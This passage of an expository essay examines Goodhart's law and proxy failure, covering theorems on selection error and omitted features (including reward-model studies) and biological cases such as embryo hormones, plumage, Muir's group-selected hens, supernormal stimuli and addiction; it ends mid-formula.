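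*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives another example, in which the goal cannot fall below zero and averages 1. Large errors occur mostly in items with a low goal value, and selection drives the average goal towards zero. If pressure is measured by the threshold on the proxy, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which seems to contradict the usual warning about heavy tails. This happens because fewer items pass a given threshold, such as 10, when large errors are rarer. If pressure is measured by the fraction of items kept, the difference disappears. In this example, the top 1 per cent average about 0.01 on the goal with either tail.

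To see which of these cases real proxies resemble, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are systems trained to score a language model's answers in place of human judges. They used the models to score tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most of the resulting score distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. A separate search for texts with unusually high scores found none high enough to cause the catastrophic outcome, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

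In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the goal rose and then fell, though it should have kept rising if light tails were enough. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because error and goal were related, so whatever earned an answer an undeserved score may also have made it worse. They also allow that better searches might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the two studies differed.

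### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy's error and the goal can be related because resources are limited. If a school moves hours from music to mathematics, its mathematics results will rise, but they will overstate how good the school is because music has suffered.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the optimisation of a proxy that leaves out part of the goal. It presents this as a problem for people who give instructions to machines, but the mathematics is not specific to machines. A state of the world, s, is a list of L features that someone values. The goal U rises with each feature, and each feature has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with each feature. The proxy rises with some of the features and omits at least one. The optimiser may move through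 the feasible states in any way, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

If this process converges, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes would then raise the proxy, which is impossible because the proxy is already at its highest value when the process has converged.

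This argument applies to any kind of optimiser, but only if the features the proxy omits compete for resources with those it measures. If music used none of the school's resources, cutting it would not raise the mathematics results. The optimiser must also be able to move resources from the omitted features to the measured ones. A school that has to teach a fixed number of music lessons cannot cut music to the minimum, although it may still neglect the quality of the lessons.

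Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof doesn't use the assumption that the goal rises with every feature, so it also covers a proxy that has no value in itself but tends to accompany the goal. Suppose people care only about x and use y as the proxy because the two have been correlated in the past. If both need the same resources, maximising y drives x to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

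Reducing an omitted feature to its minimum does not always harm the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". In one of Neth's examples, the goal is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y cannot exceed 5. Each unit of resources adds twice as much to the goal when it goes to y as when it goes to x, so putting everything into y maximises both the goal and the proxy. Showing that optimisation does damage requires a further assumption about how much the omitted features matter.

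Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a condition called compactness. For any level of the goal, the states that are within the resource limits and reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower limits on features. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction therefore eventually reaches states that either exceed the resource limits or are worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits a feature and every level u, however bad, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the goal down to u or below if the omitted feature can fall low enough.

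Diminishing returns are the intuitive reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra value it adds per extra unit of cost:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Moving resources from one feature to another improves the goal when each unit of resources adds more to the goal in its new use than it did in its old one. As the favoured feature grows, each extra unit usually adds less, either because more of the feature is less valuable or because it takes more resources to produce. The proxy measures the gain from the favoured feature but not the loss from the other, so the optimiser keeps moving resources even after the loss exceeds the gain.

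One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community equally. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the goal at first rises with such a proxy, then levels off and falls.

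### How much the omitted features must matter

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong for its purpose. He uses a simple example in which people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so the goal is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has x = y = 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Beauty, y, is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The optimiser reaches y = 0, where 2^x can be at most 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25.

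From a starting point of (3, 3), the total falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off than without optimisation. The two cases have the same goal, proxy and resource limit, and differ only in their starting point.

The trade-off gets steadily worse as the optimiser approaches the end:

| Beauty (y) | Largest possible happiness (x) | Total |
|---|---|---|
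| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 to happiness. An optimiser that starts from (2, 2) and uses the spare resources first raises the total from 4 to 6 without changing beauty. It then loses almost all of that gain by giving up beauty for more happiness.

Compactness holds in this example, yet optimising from (2, 2) improves the goal. Compactness is too weak a condition because the theorem establishes damage only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Here beauty cannot fall below zero, which prevents a net loss.

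The condition is too strong because it excludes every goal with a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than 0 on some scale, the set of states that score at least 0 includes every feasible state. The condition puts no lower limit on the features of those states, so some features can fall without limit, which makes the set unbounded and therefore not compact. But proxies can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the total x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness then fails, but the optimiser still moves to the same corner and the outcome is just as far from the best one.

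He proposes two conditions instead. One, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state that maximises the goal. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot reach any of those states. The example meets this condition because its best state contains plenty of beauty. Optimisation can still improve on the starting point under this condition, as it does from (2, 2).

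Actual Balance, a stricter condition, requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave the goal worse than if nobody had optimised. In the example, no state without beauty has a total above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), where the total is 6, but not from (2, 2), where it is 4.

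Both conditions also require less of the goal than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states count as the best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states as better or worse. Compactness requires more than a ranking, because it can hold on one numerical scale and fail on another that ranks all the states identically.

Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make its research as good as before. Neth thinks the present state of the world is reasonably well-rounded in this sense, so we should not change it radically when we can't measure everything that matters.

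That is easier to accept for a department that already does good research than for one that publishes almost nothing, where even a crude count might help. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because once we know that every omitted feature will fall to its minimum, it amounts to saying that this would be worse than the present. It is useful because it identifies what people have to disagree about, which is whether any gain in what the proxy measures could make up for the complete loss of something it leaves out.

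Neth emphasises that both of his arguments concern the long run. They describe the state the optimiser approaches if it continues with the same proxy, but not how quickly it gets there or what happens on the way. From (3, 3), the optimiser might first use the spare resources and raise the total to 6.58, or it might cut beauty and do harm from the start. A department that drops its publication target after two years may never come near the point where the theorem guarantees a loss.

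Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that under strong optimisation the harmful regime, in which the goal moves against the proxy and may fall without limit, "plausibly represents the default", because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. But the theorems on error do not establish how often real errors take the harmful forms. When errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the goal returns to its ordinary average. The unlimited loss comes from an example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed to show that such a loss is possible. Maier and colleagues are right that a good correlation in ordinary conditions does not guarantee safety under strong optimisation. But the proxy won't necessarily fail. With light-tailed, independent errors and no omitted features, more optimisation can keep improving the goal indefinitely.

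## How do living things exploit the signals by which they are selected?

Most of the theorems on error describe one round of selection from a fixed pool. In evolution, the candidates that pass leave offspring, which inherit whatever helped their parents pass, whether real quality or a way of looking good. The next round therefore starts from a pool in which the errors have spread.

*Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (McCoy and Haig, 2020) compares this process to high-stakes exams. A peahen cannot inspect a peacock's genes, so she judges his display. A pregnant woman's body, without her awareness, screens embryos by the hormones they release. In both cases the goal is healthy offspring, and the proxy is a signal that the candidates themselves produce. A mutation that strengthens the signal will tend to spread whether or not it makes its carrier healthier. The stakes are high, since at least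 22 per cent of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70 per cent, fail in the first month after conception.

Male long-tailed dance flies prefer females with swollen abdomens, which should indicate well-developed eggs. But just before joining the mating swarm, the females swallow air and inflate pouches on the abdomen, which completely hides the state of their eggs. In a related species without pouches, abdomen size still tracks egg development. Male nursery web spiders court females with food wrapped in silk, but in 58 per cent of field trials the gift was worthless, and males used more silk to wrap worthless gifts than real ones.

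### The pregnancy hormone

After ovulation, the follicle that released the egg becomes a gland called the corpus luteum. It makes progesterone, which keeps the lining of the uterus in place. In most mammals the corpus luteum depends on luteinising hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland. If LH is too low, progesterone falls and the lining comes away, taking the embryo with it. The mother's body therefore controlled the original signal, LH.

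The embryos of monkeys and apes, and separately those of horses, evolved a hormone called chorionic gonadotropin (CG) that imitates the mother's luteinising hormone (LH). The embryo releases CG into the mother's blood, where it acts on the corpus luteum as LH does, so the pregnancy can continue even if her pituitary cuts its supply of LH. McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began as a simple forgery, which let embryos bypass any test the mother's body had applied through LH.

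Mothers' bodies then evolved to require more CG. In species with CG, the amount of hormone needed to sustain the corpus luteum rises steeply after ovulation, and an embryo that cannot supply enough is lost in the next period. CG had now become a proxy for embryo quality. To make it, an embryo has to build a protein and attach sugars to it correctly, so high output shows that some basic machinery works. According to McCoy and Haig, embryos that produced a lot of CG were healthier than those that produced little.

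Embryos went on to evolve two ways of raising the level of CG that had little to do with their health. If the mother's body clears a fixed proportion of the hormone each hour, its level settles at

concentration = production rate × half-life / ln 2

where the production rate is per unit of blood volume. Doubling either the production rate or the half-life doubles the concentration. Primates raised production by duplicating the gene for the part of the molecule that distinguishes CG from related hormones. A single set of human chromosomes carries six copies, and a rhesus macaque's carries three. Until the extra copies had spread to every embryo, a sickly embryo with more copies could outscore a healthy one with fewer.

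The half-life also grew, because CG has an extra tail that slows its removal. LH has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, while estimates for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours. Even at 11 hours, producing CG at the same rate as LH gives at least 26 times the concentration. Horses independently evolved a similar tail, and LH disappears from their blood 5.7 times as fast as CG.

Each advantage lasted only until every embryo had it and mothers' bodies had come to require more. Human embryos now produce what one physiologist called "heroic" concentrations of the hormone. They need to do this for only a few weeks, because the placenta makes enough progesterone on its own by the seventh week of pregnancy.

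Researchers have measured the gene copies and the half-lives, but they have inferred the order of events. The best evidence for that order is that the amount of LH required rises steeply only in the groups of mammals that make CG. The test may still work despite this escalation. A given amount of CG is now weaker evidence of an embryo's quality than it once would have been, but a mother's body that requires more CG may still reject mostly the weaker embryos. In that case, mother and embryo both produce more hormone for roughly the same information.

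### The proxy treadmill

McCoy and Haig call this cycle the proxy treadmill. Candidates evolve ways to raise a proxy without improving, choosers evolve a stricter standard or an additional test, and candidates evolve ways round that as well. John and colleagues give it three marks:

- Instability: the two sides never reach a lasting balance, because a new way of raising the proxy can always turn up.
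- Escalation: candidates produce more of the same signal and choosers require more of it, as with the doses of CG.
- Elaboration: the signal changes its form, as CG did when it gained its tail, or choosers add new signals to the old ones.

McCoy and Haig imagine a bird species in which females prefer redder males and some males have evolved a feather structure that makes them look 25 per cent redder. Suppose a healthy male has a natural redness of 90 and a weaker one has 80. If only the weaker male has the structure, he appears as 100 and the female picks the wrong mate. Once every male has it, the two appear as 112.5 and 100 and she picks the right one again, so the structure misleads females mostly while it is spreading.

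Dwarf mongooses may have exploited a signal that later became informative again. They mark their territory with urine, and a higher mark suggests a bigger animal, but males now typically do a handstand to place it. McCoy and Haig think that once all males could do this, the height of a mark again indicated body size. A signal recovers only partly if a trick helps weak candidates more than strong ones. Undersized mongooses mark higher than their size would predict, and small dogs lift their legs at a steeper angle than large dogs.

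When a trait stops being a reliable test of males' quality, females keep their preference for it and add a new one, because other females would reject the sons of any female who dropped the old preference alone. A female who ignored redness and judged males only by their dancing might have healthier sons, but they would be drab. McCoy and Haig call the leftover preference "aesthetic residue", and suggest that layers of it help to explain why some animals' displays are so elaborate.

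### Red feathers, newborn marsupials and weeds

Biologists often cite red, orange and yellow plumage as an example of an honest signal, one that stays informative about quality even though animals would gain by faking it. Birds cannot make the carotenoid pigments behind these colours, so they have to get them from food, usually in a yellow form that their metabolism then turns red. A deep red should therefore indicate a male who feeds well or whose metabolism works properly.

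In *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers*, McCoy, Shultz and colleagues (2021) tested how far pigment explains the colour of tanagers' feathers. They compared museum specimens of one male and one female from each of ten kinds of tanager in which the males are much more vivid. If carotenoids caused this difference, the males' feathers should contain more of them. But the researchers' model estimated that the females' pigment levels were, on average, 95% of the males'.

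The feathers differed in structure instead. The barbs, the side branches of a feather, were wider in males than in females in 80 per cent of the species. In a simulation, the male shape sent about 74 per cent more light through the pigmented centre of the barb, which should make the colour richer with the same amount of pigment. Males also had upward-angled barbules, the finer branches on the barbs. In the simulation, these cut the light reflected by the feather's surface from about 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a very dark patch makes the colours beside it look more brilliant. Part of the difference between the sexes came from melanin, a dark pigment that dulls the red and was often present in the females' feathers.

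McCoy and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. They had only one pair of each kind, their instrument recorded the strength of a chemical signal rather than the amount of pigment, and their simulations used idealised feathers without pigment. More importantly, they did not test whether healthy males grow better microstructures. If healthy males do, the microstructures are informative too. The study shows that a male can probably look redder without more pigment, but not that his colour misleads females.

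Other evidence suggests that it often doesn't. *The carotenoid redshift* cites experiments in which birds with redder ornaments were healthier, had fewer parasites or did better on other measures of quality. It adds, however, that any process that makes light interact more with the pigment will redden a feather, whether or not the signal is honest. Male guppies also have carotenoid spots, and mix in red pigments that they can make themselves. The biologists who studied them concluded that this "dilutes, but does not eliminate" the information in the carotenoids. This is a partial proxy failure, and colour in many birds may be another.

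Some marsupials give birth to more young than the mother can feed, and the newborns have to crawl to the pouch and attach to a teat. John and colleagues cite a 1920 report by Carl Hartman, who saw 18 newborn Virginia opossums reach a pouch with 13 teats. McCoy and Haig describe a similar case in the northern quoll, which has eight teats and bears up to 17 young. In one litter, every newborn that failed to attach to a teat had disappeared within 12 hours.

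In 2020 McCoy and Haig left open whether newborn marsupials had adapted to this test, the race to a teat. John and colleagues, who include McCoy, later answered yes. They argue that the mother uses speed as a proxy for quality, and that newborns put too much of their growth into strong forearms, so a weaker newborn with good arms can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly. The race is real, but this explanation of the forearms is conjecture, because a newborn would need strong arms to reach a teat even if there were enough for all. Supporting it would require showing that newborns in species with more competition for teats have larger forearms at the expense of other organs.

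The chooser's goal is clearer in the case of weeds. A farmer who weeds by eye wants to remove every plant that is not the crop and uses appearance as the proxy. The weeds that look most like the crop survive and set seed, so over generations the weeds come to resemble it, which biologists call Vavilovian mimicry. The farmer's own careful weeding produces this resemblance, which does nothing for the harvest. Herbicides can select for mimicry too, but the weeds then have to match the crop in whatever the herbicide acts on.

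### Muir's hens

Livestock breeding is a good place to study bad proxies because breeders choose deliberately and can change what they measure. An obvious way to breed for more eggs is to keep the offspring of the hens that lay the most. But hens in a shared cage compete, and some peck their cage-mates to death. The geneticist William Muir told The Western Producer, a farm newspaper, that selecting productive individuals can lower the flock's output if those individuals produce more by fighting for a greater share of the resources.

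*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* distinguishes a hen's direct effect on her own performance from her social effect on the others. Call them D and S. In a cage of n hens, if effects simply add up,

own output = D + the S of each cage-mate

contribution to the cage = D + (n − 1) × S

Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays 20 more eggs a year than average but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay five fewer. The cage as a whole then lays 20 fewer. A breeder who keeps the best layers will favour her daughters, and if they inherit her temperament, the next generation will lay fewer eggs. The hen's own output is a proxy that leaves out the harm she does to the others, and in this case she lays more because of that harm.

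In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected whole families instead. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed each cock's daughters together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a unit. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives the number of birds per cage as nine. For comparison, Muir maintained an unselected line with about the same number of breeders, housed one to a cage.

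| Selected line, in shared cages | Early figure | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% (generation 2) | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, the selected hens died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens kept alone (9.1 per cent). Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir. He suggested that breeders might no longer need to trim the birds' beaks, the usual way of limiting injuries.

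Most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer. The hens lived about 2.1 times as long within the year, while each living hen laid only about 1.3 times as many eggs a day. A breeder who looked only at the laying rate of the surviving hens would have missed most of the gain.

Muir's report describes no line that he selected by individual output, so the experiment does not prove that choosing by group beats choosing by individual, although people often cite it as proof. The rise from 91 to 237 eggs is a change within the selected line. (The Western Producer wrongly gives 91 as the figure for a control group.) The unselected hens lived alone, so they do not show how much an unselected flock in shared cages would have changed over the same years. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on behaviour, reports that the breeders selected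 families for survival as well as egg production. They therefore changed both what they measured and the unit they measured it on, and the results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Later comparisons fill part of the gap. Grit's *Breed Gentler Laying Hens*, a magazine article, reports that 20 per cent of the gentler line died in communal cages, compared with 54 per cent of a control line and 89 per cent of a commercial line. The commercial line did worse than the control, which fits the idea that breeding for individual production encourages harmful behaviour, but the commercial hens may have differed from the others in many ways.

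An experiment with Japanese quail comes closer to a direct test. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes how breeders selected two lines for body weight at six weeks, with limited access to food. In the first line they considered only a bird's effect on its own weight, and in the second they also counted its effect on the birds around it. Over 23 cycles of selection, the second line gained about half a gram per hatch, while the first gained nothing and its mortality rose. Selection in the first line had favoured birds that were better at growing but worse for their neighbours, and the two changes cancelled out.

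A breeder should therefore measure groups large enough to include the harm their members can do to one another. Muir's cages met this condition, and because each family had its own cage, no family could raise its score by pecking another. Relatedness also helped, since the hens in a cage shared many of the genes that the breeder was keeping or rejecting.

*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* notes that group selection works best with small groups of close relatives that rarely exchange members, and when no survivor of a failed group gets to breed elsewhere. A breeder can impose these conditions. Most biologists consider the combination too rare in the wild to explain much cooperation there, though the debate continues.

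### Why many signals remain informative

Many biologists expect signals to keep their value, although the treadmill suggests they should keep losing it. If a signal conveyed nothing, animals that ignored it would usually do better, so a signal that persists is probably informative. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that extravagant signals are reliable because they burden the animals that produce them. A fit male can bear a larger tail than an unfit one. Alan Grafen turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1990.

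A much simpler model than Grafen's shows the logic. Suppose a male of quality q gains one unit of mating success for each unit of signal s, and that the signal costs him s²/(2q), so a given signal is cheaper for a better male:

net gain = s − s²/(2q)

This is greatest when s = q, so each male does best by producing a signal that matches his quality. Females can therefore rely on the signal, even though every male would like to appear better than he is. The table applies the same reasoning to three other situations.

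| Situation | Signal if q = 1 | Signal if q = 2 | Signal if q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is s²/(2q) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A trick halves the cost for every male | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Only the weakest male has the trick | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost is s²/4, whatever the male's quality | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If every male has the trick, signals double but still rank the males correctly. John and colleagues mention that costly signals can inflate and remain informative, citing a 2020 model by Keith Harris and colleagues. If only the weakest male has the trick, females can no longer distinguish him from the middle one. If the cost doesn't depend on a male's quality, the signal conveys no information, however high the cost.

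The last row also bears on a dispute about the handicap principle, which Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 is an erroneous hypothesis that biologists came to treat as an established principle. The model gives some reason to doubt that waste itself makes a signal reliable, because males in the last row waste just as much as the middle male in the row above and reveal nothing by it. Reliability depends instead on exaggeration harming a poor male more than a good one. According to John and colleagues, conclusions about the handicap principle often depend on which parts of the system people assume are in equilibrium. My simple table assumes that the males have adjusted fully and that the females' response stays fixed, which contradicts the treadmill.

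In *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, Harris (2024) sorts the models by their assumptions about Goodhart's law and argues that these assumptions explain why some models predict a treadmill and others predict lasting reliability.

Unlike costly signals, index signals are physically tied to the quality they indicate, so an animal without the quality cannot produce the signal. But it is hard to know in advance that animals have no way around this link. Mongooses, for example, do handstands to leave scent marks higher than their body size would otherwise allow. Some biologists regard red plumage as an index of metabolism, but feather structure can also deepen the colour. McCoy and Haig suggest that displays combining several activities, such as singing, drumming and moving the whole body, are harder to fake.

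The biologist Ronald Fisher proposed that a signal need not indicate quality to spread. If females prefer long tails, a female who chooses a long-tailed male will tend to have sons with long tails and daughters who prefer them. The trait and the preference then spread together, without any deception by males, and tails can keep growing in what biologists call a runaway process. This counts as proxy failure if biologists take the female's goal to be healthy offspring, but not if they take it to be leaving descendants, which attractive sons help her do. Tails can't grow indefinitely, because a male whose tail is too cumbersome will die before he mates. Even so, John and colleagues cite the ornithologist Richard Prum's argument that female preferences in some bird species may have produced ornaments extreme enough to raise the risk of extinction.

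These processes are difficult to tell apart in the wild. McCoy and Haig acknowledge that to demonstrate a treadmill in mate choice, researchers would need to know how much a trait burdens its bearer, whether honest signallers are fitter, and how the trait evolved. Most studies observe a species at one moment, when a signal that is becoming less reliable can look the same as one that has settled at a modest level of reliability.

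The cases suggest that a signal tends to stay informative when exaggeration harms weak candidates more than strong ones, when the signal is physically difficult to fake, or when choosers can raise their standards as quickly as new tricks spread. It becomes less informative when weak candidates gain most from an easy trick and choosers can neither detect the trick nor do without the signal. A conflict of interest between candidates and choosers makes such tricks useful, but it doesn't determine how much information the signal loses.

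## Why do evolved drives miss what they evolved for?

In mate choice and embryo selection, candidates evolve ways to pass a chooser's test. An animal's own drives can also go wrong, even if no other creature gains by misleading it. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but no animal can work out which of its actions will do that. Animals instead inherit an attraction to cues, such as sweetness, novelty or a mate's appearance, that were correlated with survival and reproduction where their ancestors lived.

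Optimisation therefore happens both over many generations, as selection shapes the drive, and from day to day, as the animal pursues the cue. The cue is a proxy for the goal, which is reproduction. If pursuing the cue no longer helps the animal reproduce, the animal will usually keep pursuing it, because selection may need many generations to correct the drive.

### Red rods and giant eggs

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on the parent's bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, describes how the biologists Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck studied this behaviour in 1950 by showing newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. The chicks pecked unusually strongly at models with a long, narrow bill. They responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white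 rings near its pointed tip, which looked quite unlike a gull's head.

Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it provokes a stronger response than the natural one. Tinbergen found the same effect in nesting birds, which preferred giant, brightly coloured plaster eggs to their own. Other researchers have since reported supernormal responses in fish, frogs and insects.

One explanation is that selection shapes preferences only through what animals actually meet. Suppose a chick pecks more at redder and thinner objects. As long as its nest contains only real bills, this preference leads it to food. An absurdly red and thin object would attract the chick even more, but this does no harm if it never meets one. The stronger attraction, an example of extremal failure, appears only when an experimenter supplies such an object.

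Something similar happens when animals learn a preference. If an animal gets food after a yellow-green light and none after a yellow light, it may later respond most strongly to a green light, which is further from yellow than the light that brought food. Psychologists call this peak shift.

It is less clear why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, which makes the red area look longer. Ross-Smith tested this on lesser black-backed gulls and found little support for it. Her chicks tended to choose food that shared the rod's stripes, redness or thinness, so the rod may attract them partly because it resembles food. She could not rule out that the response is an accident of how the chicks' nervous system works.

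The evidence for supernormal stimuli is also more mixed than popular accounts suggest. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman gave nine chicks of another gull species models with different bills. The chicks pecked the long, thin bill 20.7 times a minute on average and the standard one 26.8 times, a difference that could be due to chance. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate and colleagues, 2009) points out that herring gull chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one in Tinbergen's original data, although people often cite his work as proof that the chicks prefer red.

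Cuckoo chicks are a popular natural example, since their loud begging supposedly drives foster parents to bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment in which barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, heard recordings of these calls. Neither parent fed the young more often, and the males fed them less, so exaggerating a cue doesn't always strengthen the response. Experience can also correct a drive. Ross-Smith found that her chicks quickly adjusted their pecking to what they had encountered.

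### Beetles on beer bottles

An ecological trap arises when a change in the environment leads animals to prefer something that harms their survival or reproduction. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reported male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) recounts that Gwynne and Rentz, both biologists, were doing fieldwork near Dongara, in Western Australia, when they noticed a discarded "stubbie", a squat brown bottle, by the road.

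After finding more beetles on other bottles, the researchers placed four short beer bottles on open ground where passing males could see them. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, according to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One stayed on while ants bit its genitals. The bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the spout, so the beer was not the attraction, according to WGBH's copy of the same article.

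Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to the light reflected by small bumps on its surface. A trial with four stubbies cannot separate the two. It also cannot show how much the bottles reduced the beetles' reproduction, although they clearly led to the deaths of some males. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalls finding pieces of many beetles on the ground around the more attractive bottles, where ants had dragged them.

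In the same interview, Gwynne says males make such mistakes because sperm takes little to produce. A male therefore loses little from an occasional wasted mating, whereas reproduction demands much more of a female. A male who hesitated over every possible mate might have left fewer offspring than one who sometimes chose wrongly. The beetles' lack of discrimination may therefore have served them well until people started leaving bottles by the road.

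Mayflies and some other water insects find ponds and streams by the horizontally polarised light that water reflects. Dry asphalt and dark glass can polarise light in the same way, so the insects sometimes lay their eggs there, and the eggs dry out.

### Sweetness without sugar

Human taste can be tricked even when the person knows about the trick. A sugar molecule fits into a receptor on the tongue, which sets off a chain of signals that the brain registers as sweetness. John and colleagues treat the likelihood that a molecule will bind to this receptor as a proxy for its nutritional value. For most of human history this was a good proxy, because sweet foods usually contained energy.

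Aspartame also binds to the receptor, and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Suppose a soft drink contains 35 grams of sugar, or about 140 kilocalories. Making it equally sweet with aspartame instead takes only 35/200 = 0.175 grams. Aspartame has about as much energy per gram as sugar, but 0.175 grams provides less than one kilocalorie, so the drinker tastes the sweetness but gets almost none of the energy it used to indicate.

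If the goal is to obtain energy, the proxy has failed completely. But people who buy diet drinks usually want the taste without the calories, so the failure gives them what they want. John and colleagues call this "proxy appropriation", in which one part of a system exploits a proxy's failure at a lower level to serve its own goal. Here a person's conscious aims override the purpose for which the receptor evolved. John and colleagues note that heavy use of sweeteners brings problems of its own, so drinkers may not always get what they hoped for.

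Contraception likewise lets people satisfy a drive that evolved because it led to children. In a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues, George Ainslie observes that birth control can increase people's welfare while reducing how many children they have. So whether a drive has failed depends on whether we judge it by reproduction or by what the person wants.

Appropriation can also harm the person. John and colleagues suggest that fast-food companies profit from foods that disrupt the signals between gut and brain. The company then exploits the failed proxy for its own goal, and the customer may be worse off by any standard they would accept.

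### Dopamine and addiction

John and colleagues extend this account to addiction. They describe dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, as a proxy for value. Dopamine has more to do with wanting something than with enjoying it, though people often call it a pleasure chemical. Bursts of dopamine follow unexpected rewards and strengthen the connections between brain cells that represent whatever led to the reward. Over time, the strength of these connections comes to represent how valuable an action usually is. Possible actions compete for attention, time and energy, and those with stronger connections tend to win.

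A simplified model shows how a drug could corrupt this process. Let V be the value that the brain expects from an action and r the value the action really has for the person. The dopamine signal is the difference between them, which researchers call a reward prediction error:

δ = r − V

After each experience, V moves a fraction of the way towards r. For a good meal with r = 1, V rises to 1, the error falls to zero and learning stops. Now suppose a drug adds 3 to the signal every time, whatever it does for the user:

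δ = r + 3 − V

V now settles at r + 3. If the drug harms the user, so that r = −1, its learned value is 2, twice that of the meal. The brain learns from the signal as usual, but the signal no longer reflects what is good for the person.

Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses, and food, work and company lose some of their appeal. In John and colleagues' terms, the person's wellbeing is the goal, dopamine is the proxy, and the competing "agents" are patterns of brain activity, which cannot intend to game the proxy.

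John and colleagues rely on reviews of existing research rather than new experiments. Those reviews support the claims that many addictive drugs act on the dopamine system and that this system guides learning, but the idea that addiction is a form of proxy failure is John and colleagues' own interpretation. They also acknowledge that the mechanism doesn't determine who becomes addicted. Most people restrain such impulses, and childhood experience, laws and social surroundings all affect the risk.

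Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, accepts much of this account but questions the picture of motivation that economists often build on. In his view, the body anticipates its needs and continually balances competing demands rather than maximising pleasure or any other single quantity, and people also care about things like meaning and autonomy. This only partly conflicts with the idea that the brain ranks every option by one measure of value, because John and colleagues allow that measure to summarise many separate inputs, and someone who is both hungry and tired still has to choose between eating and sleeping.

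Ainslie raises a harder problem. Ordinary goals also get their hold on us through reward, so an account based on reward needs some way of distinguishing an addiction from a passion for music. His answer is that addictive preferences are temporary. Many experiments suggest that people discount future rewards along a roughly hyperbolic curve:

present value = A / (1 + kD)

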